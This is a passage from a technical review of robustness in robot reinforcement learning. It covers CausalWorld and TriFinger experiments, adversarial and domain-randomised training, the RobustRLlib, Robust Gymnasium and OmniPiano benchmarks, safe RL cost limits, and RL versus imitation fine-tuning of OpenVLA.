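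Their policy had no memory and could not observe mass or friction. The simulator multiplied the cube's mass and friction by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 and the table's friction by 0.5 to 1.5, and it added sensor noise and random forces on the cube. The policy still learned the task, so broad physics randomisation does not always make training fail completely on this robot.

Extra training was only one of several differences. The cube's size varied by ±3%, compared with about ±15% around the midpoint of range A. The *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during training, also received exact information that the policy did not have, such as the forces on the fingertips.

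The reward also affected how fast the policy learned. Allshire and colleagues first rewarded position and rotation separately, and the policy was still learning very slowly to rotate the cube after 1 billion steps without any randomisation. It learned much faster when they calculated the reward from the distances between the cube's eight corners and their target positions, which combines position and rotation in one measure. A longer run in CausalWorld might therefore also fail if the reward stays the same.

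A cleaner experiment would keep CausalWorld's task, reward and ranges and train four groups of agents, one for each combination of training length (100 million or 4 billion steps) and observation (with or without the hidden variables).

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents without the hidden values fail at 100 million steps and succeed at 4 billion | Too little training |
| At 4 billion steps, only agents with the hidden values succeed | No single policy without memory suits all the conditions, or training cannot find one |
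| All four groups fail | Another problem, such as the reward or too few early successes |

The second result would still leave some doubt, and the third might too. Wang and Jin report that adding variables such as weight to the observation could make learning worse, so agents might fail even when they have the information they need.

Imitation can test more directly whether a suitable policy exists. The researcher would train a separate policy for each of many fixed sets of conditions, then train one network to copy them all without access to the hidden values. If that network works across the whole range of conditions, a suitable policy exists and reinforcement learning failed to find it. If it fails, a suitable policy may still exist, because the separate policies may have used incompatible techniques.

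### Fine-tuning and staged training

Wang and Jin also tested whether an agent learns a randomised task faster if it first learns a fixed version. SAC trains a critic as well as a policy, so they could transfer both networks or only the policy. They compared the results with training from scratch, using ten seeds for each learning curve.

| What varies | In the observation? | Policy and critic transferred | Only the policy transferred |
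|---|---|---|---|
| Block size | Yes | Faster learning | Little difference |
| Goal pose | Yes | Faster learning and a higher final reward | Little difference |
| Block weight | No | An early lead, then unstable and much worse | Slightly better |

The critic's estimates seem to explain the difference. A critic trained on one block has learned what reward to expect when that block is pushed in a certain way. When the block's weight is randomised, the same push produces different results, and nothing in the observation shows the weight. The old estimates are therefore wrong for most blocks. A critic trained from scratch doesn't have these errors to unlearn.

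The first task does not have to involve pushing. In another experiment, Wang and Jin trained the agent to bring its fingers to the block while moving the block as little as possible. This took a tenth of the time needed to learn to push the block to a fixed goal, and it helped about as much when the agent went on to learn to push the block to random goals.

They also tried curricula within a single training run. A two-stage curriculum goes straight from the fixed task to the full range, while a three-stage one has a narrower range in between. The best choice depended on the variable:

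- For block size, two stages worked best. Of three times for the switch, the middle one gave the best result. After an early switch the agent had learned too little, and after a late one it had specialised too much in the fixed block.
- For weight, two stages also worked best, but with an early switch, before the agent had fully learned the fixed task.
- For goals, three stages beat two, but neither improved on fine-tuning.

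These rankings probably overstate slightly how well the curricula performed. Wang and Jin tried several schedules and compared the best one for each task with a single version of training from scratch, so the curricula had more chances to score well by luck.

The final tests used 100 episodes inside the training ranges and 100 outside them. The ranges for size, goal and weight were about 67%, 13% and 21% wider in the out-of-distribution tests. Agents that had earned more reward in training usually generalised better. In the weight task, the agent that kept only its policy was an exception. It had gained little during training but did better than the agent trained from scratch in both tests.

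### An agent with a learned causal representation

None of the 2020 algorithms has a component for learning cause and effect. CausalCF, a method by He and colleagues, adds one. A separate network observes blocks moving and learns to predict how they would have moved if the starting situation had been different. In doing so, it produces a list of numbers that should summarise the physics, and the reinforcement learning agent receives this list along with its normal observation.

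The researchers trained the prediction network on episodes from an existing pushing agent, in which the goal and the block's mass were varied. They then trained a new SAC agent with random goals for 7 million steps. In the full version of the method, training alternates between the two networks.

An agent trained on one fixed goal reached a fractional success above 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps. With random goals, plain SAC reached only about 0.8 after 7 million steps, while CausalCF matched the fixed-goal agent. The full method scored at least as well as the three alternatives on 10 of the 12 test protocols. When a new agent learning to pick up blocks received the list from the pushing task, it scored at least as well as an agent without the list on 8 of the 12.

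The picking result is weak. If the two agents were equally good and each protocol were an independent coin toss, the agent with the list would still win at least 8 of the 12 protocols about 19% of the time. He et al. also don't state how many random seeds they trained with, so luck in training could account for some of the differences.

It is also unclear whether the list works by conveying causal knowledge. As described, the list comes from the earlier training phase and accompanies every observation in the next one. If it stays constant throughout that phase, the agent can't use it to tell whether the current block is heavy or light. A comparison with a random list of the same length would show whether the list's contents matter.

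### Learning from camera images

The baseline agents received exact positions from the simulator, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from cameras. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) studied a simpler, one-finger version of CausalWorld in which the agent finds the cube through a camera. An *encoder*, a network trained beforehand on simulated pictures of the scene, compresses each image to ten numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with the joint angles and speeds.

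The researchers trained 240 encoders and 11,520 SAC policies. The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies on only four of those colours. The researchers could therefore distinguish colours that were new only to the policy from colours that were also new to the encoder.

Almost all policies learned to reach for the cube and push it to a goal. A policy's training reward helped predict its reward with colours that the encoder had seen, but not with colours that were new to both the encoder and the policy. If the encoder encodes an unfamiliar image incorrectly, even an excellent policy acts on wrong information.

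Träuble and colleagues found a way to predict how well a policy will cope with new colours. They trained a small network to recover facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured its errors on images with new colours. Encoders that gave smaller errors also tended to produce policies that coped better with new colours. The small network takes about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a reaching policy, so researchers can discard poor encoders before they start reinforcement learning.

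Many reaching policies also worked when a sphere replaced the cube. Every policy got within 5 centimetres of the sphere on average when its colour was familiar, and almost 70% did when the colour was new to the encoder. Reaching doesn't require the finger to control how the object rolls, so this result may not extend to pushing.

Results from one finger may not extend to three. Wang and Jin tried several image encoders for pushing with all three fingers, and none of their agents learned. They suspect the fingers are too small in the images for the agent to distinguish their many possible positions.

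### Transfer to the real TriFinger

Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of their reaching policies on a real robot with a red cube, and many worked without further training. They then tested 50 promising policies with green and blue cubes. About 80% of those policies placed the finger less than 5 centimetres from the cube.

The cube changed colour between training episodes, which is a mild form of domain randomisation, although the researchers describe this as transfer without it. They also selected the 50 policies partly using labelled photographs from the real robot, so 80% is not the success rate to expect from a policy chosen in simulation alone. For pushing, they show successful episodes on the real robot but give no success rate.

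Allshire and colleagues tested the full three-fingered robot on the harder task of lifting and turning a cube. They sent their policies from North America to a robot in Germany that had never been in their laboratory. A trial succeeded if the cube ended within 2 centimetres and 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of its target. The best policy succeeded in 33 of 40 trials, or 82.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 68% to 91%.

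That policy used the cube's corners in both its observation and its reward. A version with the corners only in the reward succeeded in 77.5% of trials, too close to that policy's success rate to tell the two apart. The two versions with separate rewards for position and rotation succeeded in 60% and 55%. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which introduced the simulator used here, also reports an average of 55% for a policy on the real TriFinger. All four of Allshire and colleagues' policies trained with domain randomisation, so randomisation alone did not guarantee good transfer.

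The simulation tests also covered conditions far outside the training ranges. The policy trained on cubes within 3% of the normal size still succeeded more than 80% of the time with cubes at 0.6 and 1.2 times that size. Policies trained without randomisation got worse much faster as the size changed. The benefit of randomisation was less clear for mass, because with the corner-based reward even policies trained without it were fairly robust at three times the normal mass.

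A change in proportions was harder to handle. The table shows success rates in simulation over 1,024 trials, before and after further training on other objects. EGAD is a collection of objects with varied shapes. The blocks had sides 2 to 8 centimetres long.

| Object | Trained on the cube only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| The original cube | 92.1% | – |
| EGAD objects used in further training | 84.9% | 87.2% |
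| Other EGAD objects | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Blocks with random side lengths | 46.8% | 72.9% |

The policy's performance fell by only about seven points on unfamiliar shapes, but by 45 points when side lengths were random. Allshire and colleagues conclude that scale matters more than shape. Further training on blocks recovered over half of the 45-point loss, so the original policy was a useful starting point for objects it could not yet handle reliably.

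### Recent uses of the benchmark

*Learning Multi-Objective Curricula for Robotic Policy Learning* (2021) used CausalWorld to test automatically generated curricula with PPO. It included only five of the benchmark's nine tasks because the others offered limited control over starting states and goals.

Since 2025, several papers have used CausalWorld or its robot to study *world models*, networks that predict what will happen next and can help an agent plan. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a task where the robot must reach for one of several cubes of different colours and sizes. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), only one finger can move, and touching the wrong object ends the episode with no reward. The agent receives only images, without the joint angles that Träuble and colleagues provided.

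Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save a simulation's state and run it twice from that point, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. They train a world model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. On three CausalWorld datasets with altered physics, this reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% compared with a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Training from scratch this way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding the method to an already trained model did not. The improvement in prediction doesn't establish that a robot would push blocks any better.

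*WhatIf* (2026) proposes a similar use of paired runs. Its experimental design separates interpolation results from extrapolation results and combines CausalWorld with other manipulation benchmarks, with added tasks such as grasping and handling jointed objects. CausalWorld has only one robot, so a policy that handles unfamiliar blocks with three fingers may still fail with a two-fingered gripper.

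## How robust training methods fare across many kinds of change

Most of the agents trained on CausalWorld's tasks used general-purpose algorithms, so any robustness they had came from their training conditions. Methods for *robust reinforcement learning* are designed to make agents robust. Some change the quantity the policy learns to maximise, and others train the policy against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Researchers have usually tested each method against one kind of change, on a few tasks they chose themselves. Three recent benchmarks test a wider range of methods and changes under common rules.

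### The worst case instead of the average

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over a range of contexts. The classical robust objective maximises the lowest return instead. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of contexts that the policy should withstand, the objective is

$$\pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, c).$$

The objective is to find the policy whose result in its own worst context is best. *RobustRLlib* gives the same objective with transition functions in place of contexts.

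The earlier example of pushing blocks on a frictionless floor shows how the two objectives differ. The right force equals the block's mass, the loss is the squared error, and the policy can't observe the mass. Suppose 90% of the blocks have a mass of 1 and the rest have a mass of 3.

| Objective | Best force | Loss at mass 1 | Loss at mass 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
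| Worst case | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case policy nearly triples the average loss but avoids the large loss on heavy blocks. The policy would be the same even if only one block in a million were heavy.

The result therefore depends entirely on what the designer puts into $\mathcal{U}$. Adding a single block of mass 5 raises the best force to 3, and the loss on the common light block rises from 1 to 4. An impossible context, such as a block bolted to the floor, is worse because every policy scores zero there. All policies then have the same worst result, so the objective ranks good and useless policies equally.

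Nobody can calculate exactly a neural network's minimum performance over a continuous range of conditions. Many robust methods therefore search for conditions where the agent performs badly during training, often with a second network.

### Two adversaries and a random draw

Pinto and colleagues introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, or RARL, in 2017. It treats training as a game between the policy and an *adversary*, a second policy that can push the robot. For Hopper, the one-legged walking robot, *RobustRLlib* limits the adversary to 5 newtons on the foot. Training alternates between two steps:

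1. The adversary stays fixed, and the policy learns to collect as much reward as it can while the adversary pushes.
2. The policy stays fixed, and the adversary learns which pushes lower the policy's return the most.

Once the policy can withstand one kind of push, the adversary has an incentive to find another, so training concentrates on the policy's current weaknesses. But an adversary can be too strong for a policy that is early in training. In the library's maze and car-racing tasks, the adversary starts only after a warm-up period, and its force is sometimes set to zero.

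ATLA, short for *alternating training with learned adversaries*, uses an adversary that alters the policy's observations and leaves the physics alone. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021. Each time step works as follows:

1. The simulator produces the true observation.
2. The adversary changes each number in it by at most $\epsilon$. For Hopper, $\epsilon$ is 0.075, on readings that the program has first scaled to a similar spread.
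3. The policy chooses an action from the altered observation.
4. The simulator carries out that action from the true state.

The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, and the two take turns learning, as in RARL. In a pushing task, the adversary might shift the block's observed position slightly to the left whenever a finger is about to touch it. The policy then does better if its approach tolerates this error. An extended version, ATLA-SA, penalises the policy if a small change in the observation would change its action a lot. It also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it detect a persistent error.

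Domain randomisation varies the training environment at random, without an adversary. For Hopper, the library draws gravity, body shape and motor strength from within 10% of their normal values at each reset. The library lists domain randomisation as a robust method, although the method maximises the average return.

An adversary can react to the policy at every step, while a random draw stays the same for the whole episode and may make the task easier. But an adversary finds only the weaknesses it learns to exploit, so a policy that beats it may still fail in the worst case. Each adversary is also limited to its own kind of change. For example, pushes on the foot don't reproduce the effect of a weak motor, and false observations don't reproduce the effect of a heavier body.

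### Twenty algorithms on the same grid

*RobustRLlib*, dated October 2026, contains 23 algorithms, of which 6 are standard, 15 are robust and 2 combine robustness with a safety limit. Some learn *online*, by acting in the simulator, and others learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded experience. The offline methods are also reinforcement learning because the recorded experience includes rewards.

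The 273 configurations fall into three sets of tests. The largest has 220 configurations that each change a single factor in walking, manipulation, navigation or driving tasks. Another 44 compare kinds of disturbance on Hopper, and the last nine include combinations of disturbances. Methods trained on the nominal task unless they created their own varied conditions, and the researchers then froze each policy and tested it. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 paired episodes per condition, in which the policies faced the same random draws.

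The largest set covers 20 of the algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard. The comparison uses 220,000 test episodes under changed conditions, with 110 conditions each for online and offline methods. The changes fall into four levels. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest by 0.6 or 1.4.

Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level of change, by 10.3 points of normalised return at the mildest and 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, so the lead may have shrunk less relative to the scores than it did in points.

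Much of the lead comes from the underlying algorithms, because each robust method modifies a base algorithm and some bases are better than others. The researchers therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm wherever they had tested that base. The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
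|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or observations (such as ATLA) | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, changed environment (RARL, domain randomisation) | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, with a model that generates possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The last row has the largest gain over the average standard algorithm, but most of that gain disappears in the fairer comparison. All three of its methods build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm, and their gain over IQL could be zero. The two online rows keep more of their gains in that comparison. Two of the offline rows include only one method each, so they are weak evidence about a whole type of method.

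The mix of online and offline methods also affects the robust group's overall lead. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones. If online methods scored 30 points higher on average than offline ones, this difference alone would put the robust group about three points ahead in a simple average.

### What a method's stated target predicts

The researchers recorded which kind of change each method was meant to withstand and compared this with the results of 22 tests on Hopper. They ran the tests separately for online and offline methods. They conclude that a method's stated target does not fully predict where it is strongest.

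Among online methods, domain randomisation with the base algorithm SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which targets altered observations, did best with those and with altered actions. RARL also targets changed dynamics but did not do best under them. Among offline methods, the best one varied with the kind of change.

The added strengths may have simple causes. A motor that responds late and one that responds weakly both move the robot less at first than a normal motor would, so practice with weak motors could help with short delays. ATLA-SA's memory might let it detect a motor that is always off by the same amount. The library has no version of ATLA-SA that lacks only the memory, so these results can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the adversary.

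All of these rankings come from Hopper, where a mistake of a few milliseconds can cause a fall, so they may not apply to a robot arm.

### Pushing an object under combined changes

Pusher is the library's test of manipulation under several changes at once. The settings are adapted from the work of Peng and colleagues on dynamics randomisation in 2018:

| Factor | Setting |
|---|---|
| Mass of the arm's links | 0.03 to 32 times normal |
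| Object mass | 0.11 to 3.8 times normal |
| Joint damping | 0.02 to 1,800 times normal |
| Motor strength | 0.18 to 5.7 times normal |
| Time between actions | Longer by 2.5 to 20 milliseconds on average |
| Sensor noise | One eighth of each reading's normal spread |
| Goal | 25 centimetres from its usual place |

The researchers tested what they considered their strongest robust methods, ATLA-SA for online reinforcement learning and RORL for offline. RORL trains its policy and value estimates to vary little between neighbouring states. On Pusher and in a similar test on Hopper, combining the changes lowered scores more than any one change alone, and both methods fell below half their nominal score.

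Changed dynamics caused the largest loss in both tasks, but the ranking of the other changes depended on the task. In Hopper, delays reduced the score by about two thirds, because a late action makes the robot fall over. In the manipulation task, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter.

These tests are harsh. The heaviest arm link is more than 1,000 times as heavy as the lightest, and the largest damping value is 90,000 times the smallest. Some draws may produce an arm that no policy could move properly.

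Neither method had trained with varied physics. ATLA-SA trained with false observations under nominal physics, and RORL learned from recorded data. The poor scores therefore show that robustness to false observations does not carry over to large physical changes. They do not establish how well the best available training would do, because the natural candidate for this test is a policy with memory that has trained on wide ranges of physical parameters.

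### Opening a drawer within the arm's limits

A robot can complete its task and still damage itself, for example by forcing its joints against their limits. Safe reinforcement learning treats this as a second quantity, the *cost*, and seeks the highest return among policies that keep the expected total cost below a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

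In a second manipulation test, *RobustRLlib* scores task success and cost separately. A simulated Franka arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres, and the cost measures how far it violates its joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. All five methods build on PPO, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. Each of the 14 test conditions pushes one factor beyond the range on which the randomised methods trained. For instance, cabinet mass varied by up to 20% in training and by 40% in the test. The test also delays actions by up to 67 milliseconds.

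| Method | Drawer opened | Episodes within the cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with domain randomisation | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

The two methods succeed at the task equally often. If both columns cover the same episodes, SPiDR-PPO opened the drawer within the budget in at least 83.6% of them, while the randomised policy never opened it within the budget.

SPiDR also trains with randomised physics, but it limits the cost and estimates it pessimistically. From the same state and action, it compares the next states that several versions of the physics produce. If they disagree, it adds a penalty in proportion to their variance, so training uses the cost

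$$\tilde{c} = c + 0.075\,\mathrm{Var}(s').$$

This steers the policy away from situations in which a small error in the simulator could have a large effect.

Plain randomised PPO trains without a cost budget, so its 0% does not show that randomisation made the arm less safe. A fair test of SPiDR's penalty would compare SPiDR with a policy that has the same randomisation and budget but not the extra variance term. The library's other safe method, RAMU-PPO, doesn't provide that comparison because it trains under nominal physics.

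Even the 84% figure needs careful interpretation, because training limits the average cost, while the test counts the episodes that stay within the limit. If 84% of episodes cost 10 and the rest cost 60, the average is 18, so the policy meets the training limit of 20 although 16% of its episodes exceed it. A designer who needs nearly every episode to stay within the limit has to include that requirement in the objective.

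The scores conflicted in the same way on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions.

### More tasks but fewer comparisons in Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with more than 60 tasks in eleven sets. The tasks range from simple walking robots to robot hands, kitchen tasks and teams of agents. The user picks a task and then chooses whether the disturbance affects the observation or reward, the action, or the environment.

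A disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot or a change in its surroundings. In one version of a door-opening task, a second robot arm gets in the way. Disturbances can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals, either in both training and testing or only in testing.

Gu and colleagues tested ten algorithms, with three seeds for single agents and five for teams. They tested different algorithms on different tasks and present the results mostly as learning curves. Their experiments therefore don't produce an overall ranking like the library's, but do show how standard and robust methods fail in particular cases.

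On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO's reward fell quickly as random noise in the observations or actions increased, and it fell most steeply when the noise appeared only during testing. OMPO, a method designed to handle changing dynamics, also did much worse on a four-legged robot when the wind changed and gravity varied between normal and about twice normal.

For manipulation, the researchers used two tasks in which two features change together. In one, a door's distance from the robot varies with the height of the door's handle. In the other, the robot has to lift an object whose colour varies with its position. They compared ATLA with RSC and DBC, two methods designed to learn which parts of an observation matter. RSC had the steadiest reward during training.

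RSC learns which variables affect the reward, then generates extra experience in which it changes the other variables independently. This breaks accidental links such as the one between colour and position. Here, the method designed for the kind of change being tested did best, unlike in some of the library's tests. RSC generates the extra experience while the policy is still learning, which adds work to training, and Gu and colleagues note that the method's training efficiency may need improvement.

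They also used a language model as an adversary. The program described the task to the model, gave it the current state and reward, and asked for a slightly altered state to pass to the policy. On the four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's reward more than uniform random noise in the same range did. Testing with random noise can therefore overstate robustness, even when the noise is as large as a deliberate disturbance. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

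### Robot hands at the piano

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on a much harder kind of manipulation. One to five simulated robot hands play a piano piece, and the policy controls up to 111 quantities at once. Of the benchmark's 912 task settings, 216 test robustness by changing observations, actions, rewards, gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, or the hands' starting positions, each at a low, medium or high level.

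The main score for playing is *F1*, which combines precision $P$, the share of pressed keys that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of required keys that the hands press:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A policy that presses every key has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 score is low. Playing is difficult even without disturbances. Across 16 pieces, F1 ranged from 0.88 for a slow piece by Satie to 0.25 for a movement from a Bach partita.

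Altered actions and starting positions lowered PPO's reward most, while changes to gravity and friction generally mattered less. When Xu and colleagues combined disturbances on *Für Elise* with three hands, performance fell as they added more. They started with observation noise, then added changes to the reward, actions, gravity and hand position. Because they added the disturbances in only one order, we can't tell from this experiment how much each one contributed to the overall drop.

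They also compared five algorithms on *Clair de Lune* with two hands, under noise in either the actions or the rewards. A2P-SAC, which trains with disturbed actions, did well, but so did standard SAC. EPPO, one of the robust methods, did worst. The underlying algorithm again seems to matter at least as much as the robustness method added to it, although SAC's results here come from a single piece.

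Another experiment shows that the choice of score can hide damage. Two agents controlled four hands, and the researchers added random noise to the agents' observations of the hands and piano. The reward barely changed, but F1 fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. This may be because the reward also gives credit for fingertips close to their target keys. A finger that lands just beside the right key can earn some of this credit even though it plays a wrong note or none.

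### Safety limits for robot hands

Xu and colleagues also treat safety as a second score, with limits on joint positions, motor power, collisions between hands, and the use of an "injured" thumb. They trained four safe algorithms and ordinary PPO on six tasks, with three seeds and 5 million steps per run. The tests added no disturbances, so they measure how much performance is lost to safety under nominal conditions.

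With a limit on joint positions, two of the safe algorithms, CPO and OnCRPO, reduced the cost without losing reward or F1 compared with PPO. With a limit on motor power, the safe algorithms also reduced the cost, but they played worse. A plausible reason is that a hand can often press the same key with its fingers in a different position, whereas fast playing takes power.

Power budgets in a four-hand task ranged from 4.32 to 144. CPO played worse under the two strictest budgets. Loosening the budget did not consistently help another algorithm, CUP, which had its lowest final F1 under the loosest one. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest budget on average at the end of training.

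A low cost can also indicate failure, since hands that never move use almost no power. A safety score is therefore meaningful only alongside a task score, just as the drawer results are misleading without the cost.

### How far the rankings depend on the test

Results differ across the benchmarks on which changes matter, partly because the benchmarks use different magnitudes. Changed dynamics did the most damage in the library's combined tests, whereas changes to gravity and friction did comparatively little harm in the piano tests. The piano tests alter gravity by up to about 15% at their high level, while the library's strongest level alters it by 40%, and Gu and colleagues let it double. They acknowledge that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect an evaluation.

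The size of the change also affects how the methods compare. On the walking robots, the library's randomised policies were trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The mildest test level uses 0.9 and 1.1, so these policies had been trained under those conditions, while most of the others had not. The strongest level was far outside their training range. A wider range might have changed their ranking at both levels.

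The level numbers also mean different things in different tasks. For a reaching arm, the first three levels reduce motor strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times normal, while the fourth doubles it. In one of the maze tests, the levels are different kinds of attack on the robot's actions instead of an increasing force. An average over "level 4" therefore mixes changes that nobody has shown to be equally severe.

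Measurements from a real robot can make the choice of test levels less arbitrary. For one test, *RobustRLlib* fine-tunes the vision-language-action model π0.5 by imitation to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The real robot's logs showed an action delay of 83 milliseconds, which the paper uses as the second of four levels. Readers can then see which levels are milder or more severe than the delay on the real robot.

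In the simulated version of this task, the model kept 95% of its nominal score under the strongest change of gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The amount of change in the image was a poor predictor of the drop in score, since brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur and had almost no effect. The score measures how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, so these percentages are not success rates.

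The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. In the library, SAC and other algorithms that reuse old experience generally scored higher on the walking robots, while PPO and similar algorithms did better in one of the mazes and in car racing. A benchmark with more walking tasks would therefore favour robust methods built on SAC, regardless of the protection they add.

Different training budgets also make the methods harder to compare. The library trains SAC and its robust versions for 1 million steps and PPO for 2 million, because PPO learns less from each step. On one walking robot, PPO still took 0.8 hours of computing time compared with 1.6, so which method had the larger budget depends on whether it is measured in steps or hours.

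ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, two and a half times as many as the PPO baseline. This ratio comes from the original ATLA experiments, so the results are comparable with the earlier ones, but some of ATLA's lead could come from longer training. PPO was still improving between 1 and 2 million steps, and training it for 5 million would show how much of the lead remains.

For the drawer, the researchers matched the main training interactions at about 157 million per method. This total excludes the eight auxiliary simulations per environment that SPiDR-PPO uses to measure disagreement. The extra simulation is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0% and 84%, since the randomised policy wasn't trained to reduce the cost and more training wouldn't change that. It matters more when comparing SPiDR with another safe method, where both policies would be trained to stay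 within the budget.

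## Reinforcement learning against imitation in fine-tuning robot models

The tests in *LIBERO-MAX* didn't establish whether reinforcement learning would have prepared the fourteen models better for mid-episode changes than imitation did. It might have, because trial and error puts a robot in situations that the demonstrations don't contain. To compare the two methods, researchers fine-tune the same pretrained vision-language-action model either by reinforcement learning in a simulator or by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations.

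### How small errors grow

Most demonstrations show a task going well. A policy that imitates them learns what to do along the demonstrated path, but small errors in its actions can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse.

Suppose the policy leaves the path with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, never gets back, and loses 1 for every step off the path. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss is at most

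$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

so a task twice as long can cost about four times as much. A policy that always gets back within $k$ steps loses at most about $\epsilon k T$, which only doubles when the task is twice as long. Liu and colleagues cite Ross and Bagnell's work from 2010 for this quadratic growth.

Being able to recover from mistakes can greatly raise a policy's success rate, even if it makes just as many of them. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 80 steps, a policy that can't recover succeeds 45% of the time. A policy that recovers from nine out of ten mistakes succeeds 92% of the time.

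Reinforcement learning trains the policy in the states that its own mistakes lead to, so the policy practises recovering from them. If the arm drops the object, picks it up again and finishes the task, the attempt still earns the reward. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should help most when a change puts the robot or the objects in unfamiliar positions, and less when only their appearance changes.

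### OpenVLA on a simulated table

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA to put an object on a plate with a simulated robot arm. At each step the model received one camera image and the instruction, and it had no memory. In every training episode, the simulator picked one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and placed the object and the plate at random within a rectangle. The arm always started in the same pose.

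A motion planner (a program that calculates a path for the arm) produced the demonstrations for imitation. The researchers trained on sets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that number for the comparison.

The reinforcement learning policy was trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Before this, the model learned by imitation from 140 demonstrations, which halved the number of steps PPO needed, though the final reward was similar without them. PPO did better than two algorithms popular for language models: GRPO, which scores each attempt against a group of others, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse recorded attempts.

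On unseen objects and tables, PPO overtook the imitation policy after about 0.4 million steps in the simulator. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 0.3 million recorded actions, judging by the average demonstration length in the largest set, so both methods had used similar amounts of experience at that point. PPO kept improving and ended 42.6% better than the imitation policy. This must be a relative gain, because the paper's full results show PPO ahead by 26 percentage points on unseen objects and 12.5 on unseen tables.

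Fifteen further tests fall into three groups. Five change the *vision* by using new tables or laying shifting textures over the image. Seven change the *semantics*, for instance with new objects, reworded instructions or a second object that the robot should leave alone. Three change the *execution* by starting the object and plate outside the training rectangle, starting the arm in a random pose, or moving the object to a new place at the fifth step. The table gives the average success rate for each group and the relative drop from the training conditions.

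| Test conditions | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Relative drop, imitation | Relative drop, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Vision | 64.2% | 76.6% | −18% | −18% |
| Semantics | 54.0% | 72.8% | −31% | −22% |
| Execution | 39.8% | 78.3% | −49% | −17% |

Reinforcement learning has a large advantage over imitation in execution and a moderate one in semantics, as expected if it teaches policies to recover from mistakes. When the object jumped mid-episode, the imitation policy succeeded in 29% of episodes and the PPO policy in 75%. With a random starting pose, they succeeded in 34% and 80%. Neither policy had trained with such changes, but the PPO policy's training attempts had covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the planner's closely spaced paths, from which the imitation policy learned. In recorded examples,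 the imitation policy continued its movement after missing the object, while the PPO policy tried again.

Liu and colleagues write that the two methods perform comparably in the training conditions, but their full results show a gap of nearly 16 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for each method. So part of PPO's lead in unfamiliar conditions was already present in the training conditions. They also describe the result for vision as a tie, in that both policies lost the same share of their success when the images changed. But the PPO policy started higher and still succeeded more often in all five visual tests, by 7 to 16 points.

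The groups are named after what changed, which may not be what the policy got wrong. With unseen objects, the imitation policy grasped the right object in 82% of episodes and the PPO policy in 88%, a gap of 6 points, but the gap in completed tasks was 26 points. The imitation policy therefore usually recognised and grasped the new object, but it failed more often than the PPO policy to hold it or put it on the plate. Some of the PPO policy's advantage under "semantics" may therefore come from better handling rather than better understanding.

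The comparison covers one simulated task, and the planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps or second attempts, which human demonstrations sometimes include. The result may therefore not apply to imitation in general.

### A reproduction with a stronger imitation policy

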